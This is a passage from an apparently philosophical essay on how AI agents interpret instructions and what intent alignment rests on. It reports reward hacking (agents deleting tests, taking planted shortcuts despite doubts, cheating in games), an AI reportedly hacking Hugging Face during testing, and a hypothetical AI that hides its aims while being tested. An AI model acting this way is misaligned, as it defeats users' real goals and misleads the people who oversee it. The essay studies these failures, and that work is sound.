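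The test is still useful evidence about correctness, mainly when a model does badly on it. If an agent deletes one set of files when the user writes "Delete all the test files" and another when the user writes "Remove every test file", at least one response probably isn't what the user intended. But an agent that responds the same way to both may still be wrong, for example if it deletes every file on the machine. An agent that recovers intentions should usually respond the same way however a request is phrased, but so should an agent that follows a fixed rule. To tell them apart, we again need cases where the same words go with different intentions.

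### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, comes closer to this by keeping the end of the message the same. In each message, someone shares something they have made and ends with words such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The text before this suggests that the sender wants either recognition or critical evaluation. For example, one sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share things, while another says "Be blunt". Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each wish.

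Kwon then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the sender's wish from the model's activations just before the model replied. Because the final words are the same in both cases, the probe has to use something the model has carried forward from the earlier text. Kwon also trained the probe on seven of the eight wordings and tested it on the one left out. On this test, a classifier that only counted words did no better than guessing, while the probe was right every time at its best layer in all six models. It was right 99 per cent of the time in two base models, which fits the finding that base models can learn to follow instructions from training on answers alone.

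The probe may be responding to the content of the earlier text. If the sender writes "Be blunt", any model that keeps a summary of the message will retain the request for bluntness. Millikan would also expect a competent hearer to have this record of what the sender said. Kwon partly addressed the problem by having both groups of senders make an explicit request, one for celebration and the other for criticism. In the four models tested, the probe was right at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for word counts. So the probe detects more than the presence of a request, but it could still be responding to the request's content.

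In a harder version, the sender never states whether they want appreciation or criticism. The object is either a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests that the sender wants appreciation, or a piece for the sender's portfolio, which suggests that criticism would be welcome. The probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for word counts. But a present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio piece. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it was right 83 per cent of the time in one model and 63 per cent in another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of what the probe detects is therefore independent of warmth, but not very much in the second model.

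The best evidence against the content objection comes from 23 messages that Kwon wrote without a template, including one from someone six months sober who wanted to tell somebody. A probe trained only on stated wishes classified all of them correctly. These messages share little wording with the training set, so the probe must rely on something more general than particular sentences. That could still be content, such as personal achievement, and 23 messages are a small sample. A probe alone may never resolve the objection, because a model can infer the sender's wish only from the text, and whatever in the text indicates the wish is also content.

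It is also doubtful that all these wishes are communicative intentions. A sender who asks for bluntness intends the reader to recognise that wish and act on it, but one who mentions a mother's birthday may hope for praise without intending anyone to recognise the hope. On Grice's account, the praise would then be the purpose behind the message but not part of what the sender meant.

### Representing a wish and acting on it

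A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Kwon therefore also checked the replies, and counted a wish for recognition as honoured if the model did not offer feedback. Kwon scored them using a list of phrases, and the scores matched the majority judgement of three human judges on 88 per cent of a sample of 60. The table shows how often each model honoured the wish, with and without an intervention called steering.

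| Model | Wish honoured, ordinary reply (%) | Wish honoured, with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

Three of the six models honoured the wish only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, although the probe could detect it in all of them. Kwon concludes that these models usually register what the sender wants but often fail to act on it. The difference between the messages still affected their replies, since the same three models offered feedback to 68 to 80 per cent of the senders who asked for it but to only 35 to 43 per cent of those who wanted recognition. Kwon doesn't claim that honouring the wish is always right. A reader may see that someone wants praise and still think a suggestion would do them more good.

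Kwon steered models by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to their activations at one layer while they wrote their replies. The pattern came from a classifier that distinguishes the two wishes, and it shifted the activations toward those associated with a wish for recognition. Steering greatly improved the three models that had done badly. In the two smaller Qwen models, none of 48 random patterns of the same size had as large an effect.

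But steering also suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. The share of these senders who received it fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, and from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama. Steering might therefore just turn feedback off. Kwon replies that the steering pattern has little in common with the pattern that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, though Kwon estimated this second pattern less precisely. We would also expect requested feedback to drop if steering made a model treat every sender as wanting recognition, so the drop doesn't clearly support either explanation.

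Two other results make the link between the representation and the behaviour less certain. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the wish perfectly at layer 24, but steering had almost no effect there and began to work only some layers later. Kwon notes that this pattern might also occur with information that a model does act on. Kwon also tested another pair of wishes, for sympathy with a problem or for help solving it. The probe identified these from context 71 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for word counts, but steering towards sympathy worked no better than adding random patterns.

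This study bears on the claim about process. Kwon has some evidence that models represent what a sender intends, and stronger evidence that they can do so without acting on it. Similarly, an agent could represent the user as wanting only the project's files deleted and still run a command that deletes more. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's work on six small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, honoured the wish 78 per cent of the time. Kwon could not examine the leading commercial models because their developers don't give outsiders access to the activations.

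### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

Sometimes a hearer has to learn how much to infer from a particular speaker's wording. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions from two imaginary speakers for building with coloured blocks. After asking for a stack of three green blocks, a speaker might ask for a yellow stack next to it without saying how high. The natural inference is that it should also have three blocks. Such inferences are always right when one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a number or a colour, but only 4 times in 12 when the other, Literal Lisa, does. After each attempt, the builder learns what the speaker had in mind.

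In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, a game called Build What I Mean, they could ask one question about each instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A builder who asks and then builds correctly gets 5 points. A builder who guesses with probability *p* of being right can expect 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, points, so asking is better when *p* is below 75 per cent.

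Each speaker gave 12 incomplete instructions and 8 complete ones. On the incomplete ones, a builder who always made the natural inference without asking would score 120 with Pia and −40 with Lisa, assuming no mistakes in placing the blocks. A builder who always asked would score 60 with each. The best strategy is to trust Pia and ask Lisa for clarification, which would score 180 in total, though a real builder would lose some points while learning which speaker to trust.

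| Model | How much less confident with Lisa, on incomplete instructions | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4 |

GPT-5.1 was clearly less confident with Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. It would have got 80 per cent of the structures right without asking questions if it had always made the natural inference and placed every block correctly. Gemini was somewhat less confident with Lisa, but it asked both speakers about nearly everything and so wasted points on questions to Pia. Claude's confidence ratings were almost the same for both speakers, so its similar questioning of them shows a failure to notice the difference more than a failure to act on it.

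Bila and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between judgment and action. That conclusion would be more secure if the ratings and the questions came from the same sessions, since asking a model to rate its confidence may make it consider its uncertainty. The models also asked only 168 questions in total, over four sessions each. In an earlier experiment with people, half the participants asked questions even though they got no replies, and they did so on 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's. Outside the building game, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous query but rarely ask about it.

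The scoring in the building game is intentionalist, since it counts the builder as right only if it builds what the speaker had in mind. An anti-intentionalist could object that if Lisa wanted a stack of two but asked only for "a yellow stack", a builder who made it three high fully understood her. The results also bear on the claim about process, because GPT-5.1's lower confidence indicates that it kept track of something about Lisa, perhaps what she tends to intend. But it might only have recorded that her incomplete instructions often led to errors, much as the urns in Skyrms's model record which actions have succeeded. When the researchers asked the models to compare the speakers, the models reported that Lisa had left out more information. Both speakers had left out the same amount, so any picture the models had of Lisa's habits was wrong in an important respect.

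### A test with the colleague's files

A better test of the rival accounts can reuse the earlier example of a project note that the user may not have seen, and also vary whether what the note says is true. Psychologists vary what a speaker knows in the Director Task, in which a participant follows instructions from someone on the other side of a grid. Some cells have backs that block the speaker's view, as *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explains. If the speaker asks for the smallest star, the participant should ignore a smaller one that the speaker can't see. People don't always do this. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a case from a study by Keysar and colleagues (2000) in which the speaker asked a participant to move the tape, meaning a cassette they could both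 see, and the participant reached for a roll of adhesive tape that was hidden from the speaker.

Suppose the project folder now contains five tests belonging to a colleague. The user looks through a list of the folder's test files in the morning, receives a message from the colleague at noon, and types "Delete all the test files" in the afternoon. In half the sessions, the colleague has just added the five tests and says so in the message. In the other half, the tests were on the morning's list, and the colleague says they are now in another folder, but the move failed and they are still in the project folder. In each case, the user either has or hasn't read the message. The agent can see the folder, the message and a record of what the user has opened.

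The table shows whether four kinds of agent would take the user to have meant the colleague's files.

| Message at noon | Has the user read it? | Agent goes by the open folder | Agent goes by what was there in the morning | Agent goes by which files the user has seen or read about | Agent goes by what the user believes is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests added | No | Yes | No | No | No |
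| Tests added | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests moved (but still there) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests moved (but still there) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that follows a convention that "all" covers the open project will include the files every time. An agent that tracks what the user has paid attention to, as Millikan thinks young children do, will exclude them only if the user has never come across them. The last row separates this agent from one that represents beliefs, because there the user has seen the files but thinks they are somewhere else, and so doesn't mean them. Simple cues won't help, because reading the message leads the user to include the files in one case and exclude them in the other.

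The researchers should first give the sessions to people and drop any on which those people disagree. Some may think that a user who has just read about new tests would not casually include them in "all". The researchers should then vary the story, for example by replacing the tests with invoices or photographs. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) varied beliefs in a comparable way, changing whether the speaker and the listener knew that a window's handle was broken, to see whether this affected how a model interpreted an indirect remark.

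The researchers should also measure interpretation and action separately. If the message about the move is unread, the user means the colleague's files, but a good agent would mention the message before deleting them. So in some runs the researchers would ask the agent which files the user meant, and in others they would let it work on a copy of the folder. The runs have to be separate because asking the question could change what the agent does. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports that nine models made the correct move in a version of the Director Task 12.0 per cent of the time on average, and 59.3 per cent when they were first asked which blocks the speaker could see.

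The agent should be able to ask a question for a small penalty, and asking should be scored separately. Otherwise a lucky guess counts as much as finding out, as *HiL Bench* points out about tests of coding agents. The test should also include sessions without the colleague's files, in which the agent should proceed without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs its ambiguous tasks with similar versions, which penalise an agent that asks every time.

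With an open model, the researchers could also train a probe for what the user believes, using stories about other things, such as where someone thinks a parcel is, and then steer the model with the pattern the probe identifies. If the model uses that representation to interpret the instruction, steering should change which files it takes the user to mean, but not its answer when asked which files are in the folder. That effect would be more specific than the general loss of feedback in Kwon's experiment.

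If a model matched the last column across many unfamiliar stories, the learned-pairings explanation would be hard to maintain, since the pairings would have to be so general that they amounted to tracking the user's beliefs. A model that matched the first column would not be recovering intentions in these cases, but it might still be doing what its team's convention requires, so the test can't be used to decide what counts as correct. A model might also match the last column when asked what the user meant but the first when it deletes files. The colleague would lose the files whether this was the kind of gap that Kwon and Bila and colleagues describe or the agent was knowingly departing from the user's wishes.

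## What intent alignment could rest on, tried on one instruction

A user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour in 2025. Models exploited flaws in the tasks METR gave them, but when METR asked about it, they answered that the user had not intended this. So knowing what a user means doesn't seem to be enough for intent alignment, which in Christiano's terms requires the agent to try to do what the user wants.

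A model's answer afterwards is weak evidence, though, because the model may not have considered the user until it was asked. What agents write about their work without being asked is better evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Taking one is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Two judges agreed that agents had done this in 681 runs, and a language model then sorted those runs by what the agents had written.

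| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 42.7 |
| Questioned whether its method was valid | 113 | 16.6 |
| Discussed only whether the result would hold for new data | 225 | 33.0 |
| Showed no awareness of a problem, or wrote nothing usable | 52 | 7.6 |

Most of these runs don't show an agent knowingly going against the user's wishes, because an agent that presents a shortcut as a success may expect the user to be pleased. The clearer cases are the 113 runs in which the agent doubted its own method but submitted the work anyway.

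*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports similar evidence from games. Some models stated the rules in their reasoning, dismissed the legitimate options and then cheated, and a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. The researchers contrast this with a child who knows the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but occasionally puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Repetition alone proves little, since a faulty program also repeats its errors. But a model that states a rule before breaking it has probably not misunderstood the rule. It may, though, have represented only the rule, not anyone's intention that it play fairly.

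Agents can also go beyond what their task authorises. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The break-in shows why an account of intent alignment has to explain both which response to an instruction is right and what would make an agent reliably give it. It doesn't by itself show that the AI knew what its testers wanted.

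### The user's actual intention

If the user's intention is the standard, an agent told to "Delete all the test files" should delete the project's test files but not the colleague's, because the user meant only the project's. People appeal to this standard when they say "That's not what I meant." It also gives the right answer when the user types the wrong word. Suppose the user has been converting text files to PDFs, no longer needs the originals, and types "test" instead of "text". An agent that deletes the tests follows the wording of the instruction but fails to do what the user wanted.

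The user may have had no intention about some files, such as the file of invented customer orders that both the tests and the sales demo use. The user's intention can still determine what to do with the other files. But until the user decides about a file like this one, the agent needs a reason other than the user's intention for leaving it where it is.

Instructions with several authors are more difficult. Many teams keep a document of standing instructions that their agents read before starting work. Suppose an engineer on a phone app wrote "Delete the test files before each release" under a heading about the app. A tester added "all" after finding some files left over. Later, a manager tidying the document moved the sentence to the top, where it seems to apply to all the team's projects. The engineer and the tester were thinking only of the app, and the manager wasn't thinking about tests,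 so none of them intended the instruction the agent now reads.

Lawyers have long faced the same problem with statutes. In *Does Legal Interpretation Need Paul Grice?*, the legal philosopher Matczak points out that some people draft a bill, others promote it, many vote on it, and later legislatures amend it. He thinks this makes it impossible to identify the intention behind the text. Interpreters who look for one anyway have to imagine a single rational lawmaker, which he regards as a kind of anthropomorphism because it treats the orderly structure of a text as somebody's state of mind.

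An intentionalist might reply that a group can adopt a plan. If the engineer, the tester and the manager had met and agreed on a list of folders, they would have had a shared intention for the agent to follow, but they never met. The intentionalist might instead say that whoever starts the agent adopts the standing instructions as her own. That works if she has read them, but often she hasn't.

Another option is to rank the authors. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) placed its own instructions above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. When two instructions at the same level conflicted, the later one replaced the earlier one. Ranking settles whose intention prevails when two people want different things, but it can't supply an intention for a sentence that none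 of its authors meant. The objection therefore succeeds against standing instructions of this kind, though it is weak against a request that one user has just typed.

### Agreement in practice

The philosophers Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya, drawing on Wittgenstein, proposed in 2024 that alignment is "aligned performance between agents". In their simplest example, someone asks a calculator for 3 + 3. If it answers 6, it is aligned with its user in the basic sense, whether or not it has goals or values. By this standard, an agent handles "Delete all the test files" correctly if it does what people familiar with such requests would expect, which is to delete the project's test files and leave the colleague's folder alone.

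Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya think people carry out instructions in similar ways because they share a psychological, social and cultural background. They doubt that developers can replace this background by adding explanations to an instruction. A system told to fit as many oranges as possible into a space may squash them. If its developers forbid squashing, it will use the next most efficient method, which may be just as unwelcome. The user could likewise add "except my colleague's files" and "except anything the sales team uses", but would never be sure the list was complete.

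They recommend training that relies less on explanation. Developers could show a system how different people carry out the same command in different settings, or tell it only whether each of its attempts was satisfactory. Either way, the system would also learn about the background of the people involved. Suppose programmers at one company use "test files" to include the data that tests read, and programmers at another don't. A system trained this way could learn to do what each group expects without being given a definition.

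Two agents can perform alike until circumstances change, which is a problem for this standard. An agent might learn to clear whatever folder is open. For a year, every project has its own folder, so nobody can tell this agent from one that tracks who owns which files. Then the team moves everything into a single folder, and at the next request the agent deletes the colleague's tests. If alignment depends only on past performance, the agent was aligned for a year and then stopped being aligned, although nothing in it had changed.

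Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya begin their paper with a more alarming case. People ask a powerful AI to reduce the number of people with cancer, and it does so by poisoning the water supply. They add that testing it in a simulation first would not have helped, because the AI would have realised it was being tested and behaved as everyone expected until its release.

They could reply that performance includes what an agent would do in other circumstances. The agent that clears the open folder would always have deleted the colleague's tests if they had been there, so it was never aligned. This reply seems right, and it still doesn't make the standard depend on mental states. But nobody can observe everything an agent would do. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended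 ways in new situations. To predict what an agent will do with a single shared folder, its developers need to know how it chose the right files when the folders were separate. The agent's representations are therefore important evidence about its alignment, even if alignment itself consists in performance.

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya also accept a limit, since some situations are so new that people have no shared practice for them. In one of their examples, a chess player with a minute to move accidentally knocks over some pieces and has to put them back. The practice of chess may not settle whether the time this takes counts. They think people cope by reassessing the situation, whereas machines can only follow the guidelines they already have. This contrast is hard to maintain for a language model that asks a question, reads the reply and changes its plan. But the limit applies to people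 and machines alike, since neither can conform to a practice that doesn't exist yet.

### What training selected for

On Millikan's account, functions arise from a certain kind of history. Training gives a model's responses that kind of history, because it strengthens whatever in the model led to high-scoring responses. Suppose responses to requests like "Delete all the test files" scored well because they removed the files that users wanted removed. Then the function of such responses is to remove those files, and an agent that deletes the colleague's tests has malfunctioned, as an eye does when it closes too late to keep out a fly.

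This account improves on agreement in practice because it lets us count a response as a failure even if the agent has always responded that way. It also suggests what "trying" could mean for a system whose motives are obscure. An agent would be trying to do what the user wants if its training had shaped its responses to achieve that, whether or not it represented the user.

Philosophers have applied such ideas to language models. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Jumbo Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words that models produce and argues that those words' meaning depends on the language that already existed. Neither proposal explains what an agent's actions are for. The word "test" could keep its function among English speakers while training gave the agent's way of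 responding to it a quite different function.

That different function might be to earn full marks from a grader. Suppose an automatic grader lists the files in the project folder after each training run and gives full marks if none has "test" in its name. Deleting the tests earns full marks, but so does renaming them or deleting everything on the machine. The grader doesn't cover the colleague's folder. If these responses survived because they earn full marks, then earning full marks is their function, and the agent that renames the tests is functioning properly.

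*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect this outcome. The researchers tested language models in versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple artificial environments from 2017. They concluded that reward hacking results from the basic setup of having capable models optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want, not from particular training choices. That is a broad conclusion from simple environments, but it fits the example, where any check of file names alone will reward renaming.

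A defender of functions might compare the agent to a frog, which snaps at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things. Philosophers have argued over whether the snapping is for catching food or for catching small dark things. Millikan answers that it is for catching food, because food kept the frog's ancestors alive. By the same reasoning, the defender might say that responses to "Delete all the test files" are for satisfying users, and that passing the check was only a sign that they did.

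The comparison fails, however, because food nourishes the frog directly, while only the score changes the model during training, whether or not a user is satisfied. The defender can appeal instead to a slower kind of selection, in which developers abandon checks that reward renaming and customers abandon agents that lose their files. Over several generations of models, satisfying users would then be part of the reason models with these habits exist. This is a good reply, but it gives the agent's responses two functions, satisfying users and satisfying the grader, and these conflict in places the grader doesn't check, such as the colleague's folder.

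A response's function is also hard to check. A function in Millikan's sense depends on history, so two identical models could have responses with different functions if different graders had trained them. A user who watched the agent work for months, or even examined everything inside it, would still need to know how its developers had scored it.

### Public meaning and published rules

The standard could instead be what the words publicly mean in their setting, together with the developer's published rules for interpreting them. Many countries similarly have statutes that set out how to interpret other statutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that include guidance on how their models should interpret requests.

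OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means that the model should understand what OpenAI, developers and users want and value, rather than obey them literally, and use judgement when its understanding is incomplete. In one example, a person comparing job offers has mentioned before that she likes predictable hours. The model may rely on this if it tells her so and lets her correct it. An agent could treat "all" the same way, by telling the user that it has taken the request to cover only this project.

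The 2025 version covered similar requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant misunderstands and deletes all the files. OpenAI listed deleting files as a side effect that models should minimize, and recommended making backups and choosing easily reversed steps. If a user asked the model to delete old promotional emails, it was supposed to suggest archiving them instead. OpenAI also told its models to assume, unless they had reason not to, that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. Such a person doesn't want to destroy a colleague's work. Under these rules, the agent would list the project's test files, move them to a place where the user could recover them, and leave the colleague's folder alone.

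In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but regrets one change. Controlling side effects used to be a root-level principle, which no user or developer could override. It is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Someone who types "Delete all the test files, and don't bother with backups" can therefore waive the backups, but this doesn't extend "all" to any more files than before.

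Anthropic also asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in 2026, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. According to thezvi, OpenAI still relies on rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Both approaches should lead an agent to spare the colleague's files. They are more likely to lead to different actions in situations the writers didn't foresee. A model with good judgement may handle such a situation well, but outsiders can check conduct more easily against a rule. OpenAI gives this as one reason for publishing the Model Spec. People can tell whether some behaviour is a fault or what the company wanted, and the company can't change the rules without saying so.

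OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to clarify it. The Spec's examples serve a similar purpose by showing how to apply a principle. But thezvi complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. This is a serious fault if the examples are to work as precedents. A ruling that an agent mustn't delete everything on a desktop doesn't help it decide what to do with data that both the tests and the sales demo use.

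Legal philosophers disagree about how to settle such cases. Matczak discusses *Nix v. Hedden*, a US Supreme Court case about whether tomatoes were fruits or vegetables under a statute that taxed the two differently. Tomatoes are botanically fruits, but the court went by ordinary speech and decided in 1893 that they were vegetables. Some philosophers, including Andrei Marmor, would start with the plain meaning of a statute and turn to the lawmaker's intention if that meaning is ambiguous. Matczak would rely on conventions and on how the parts of the text fit together, including its definitions and which provisions take priority.

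OpenAI and Anthropic side with the intentionalists on users' requests, since they want their models to look beyond the wording to what the user wants. This is reasonable, because Matczak's case against legislative intention depends on many people contributing to a statute and on the time that may pass before anyone interprets it. A user who has just typed a sentence is one person, and the agent can ask her what she meant.

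Matczak's objections do apply to the Model Spec itself. OpenAI says dozens of people have written parts of it and many more have commented. When it is unclear how the Spec applies, OpenAI wants readers to consult the preamble, so they use one part of the document to interpret another. Anthropic combines Matczak's method with the one he opposes. It asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the constitution most coherent, and to judge this partly by what Claude understands of the company's broader intentions.

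His method would also give the phone-app team's agent an answer. If every other instruction at the top of their document applies to all projects, so does the one about test files. But the agent would then delete every project's tests before each release, which nobody on the team wants. So the structure of a text can give it a definite meaning that is still a bad guide to action. A rule in favour of reversible steps would limit the damage, but it wouldn't make this the right interpretation.

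Unconventional requests cause a different problem. Suppose the user types "Do to the test files what we did to the Oslo invoices." The team copied those invoices to an external drive, waited a month and then deleted them. No convention of English connects the Oslo invoices with those steps, and the Model Spec could not have covered them. As with Grice's one-pound pay cut, the hearer has to work out what the speaker has in mind. The agent has to find out what happened to the invoices and whether the user means the copying, the month's wait or the whole procedure.

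A published rule can cover requests that nobody foresaw. OpenAI can instruct its models to consider the context of any unusual request, and to ask if they are still unsure. But a rule requiring an agent to find out what the user intends makes the user's intention the standard again. For such requests, public meaning and published rules are not a foundation independent of the user's intention.

### Whether these standards replace the user's intention

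The slip of typing "test" for "text" shows how much the other standards depend on intention. A colleague who had followed the user's work on the PDFs would ask, "Don't you mean the text files?" In its 2025 rules, OpenAI similarly told its models to take special care when the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", and to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. But the sentence "Delete all the test files" is fine in itself, and is a mistake only because the user meant something else.

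Matczak could object that the sentence doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, and that an agent can notice this without thinking about anyone's intention. That is true, and an agent may in fact detect the slip this way. But the sentence would fit just as badly if the user had finished with the PDFs and moved on to another job. The agent should delete the tests in that case, but not if the user slipped. The conversation up to that point could be the same in both cases, so only what the user meant can determine whether the agent should delete them.

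Functions depend on intention in a similar way. If a grader gave full marks for deleting the tests after the user's slip, its developers would consider it a bad grader because the user had wanted the text files deleted.

For an ordinary request, therefore, the user's intention is still the standard, and practice, training and published rules explain how an agent could meet it without representing it. If an agent had a trained habit of staying inside the open project, listing files before removing them, and stopping when a request fits badly with what came before, it would do what its users intended nearly all the time. It might do better than an agent that represents what the user wants, since the models in Kwon's study often registered a sender's wish and then failed to act on it.

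If the user meant only the files made that morning but gave no sign of it, an agent that clears the whole project folder has not done what the user intended. But it would be unfair to blame the agent, or to count the episode as evidence that it was badly trained, because it could not have known what the user meant. Public meaning and shared practice therefore replace the user's private intention as the standard for judging the agent, though not for judging the result.

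These standards also apply when there is no intention to meet, as with the invented customer orders and the phone-app team's instruction about every project's tests. In both cases, shared practice and a rule favouring reversible steps support leaving the files in place and asking.

Finally, a user may have a clear intention that the agent should not carry out. Suppose the user has quarrelled with the colleague and types "Delete all the test files, including hers." The agent's permissions allow it to do this, and it has no doubt about what the user means. But access to the colleague's folder doesn't show that she or the company has agreed to the deletion. The OpenAI rules of 2025 required an agent to stay within a scope agreed with the user and to consider the interests of third parties when interpreting instructions. If the agreed scope was the project, the agent should refuse to delete anything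 in the colleague's folder, and should say so. It would be wrong to delete only the project's test files and report that it had done what the user asked, since it knows that the user asked for more.
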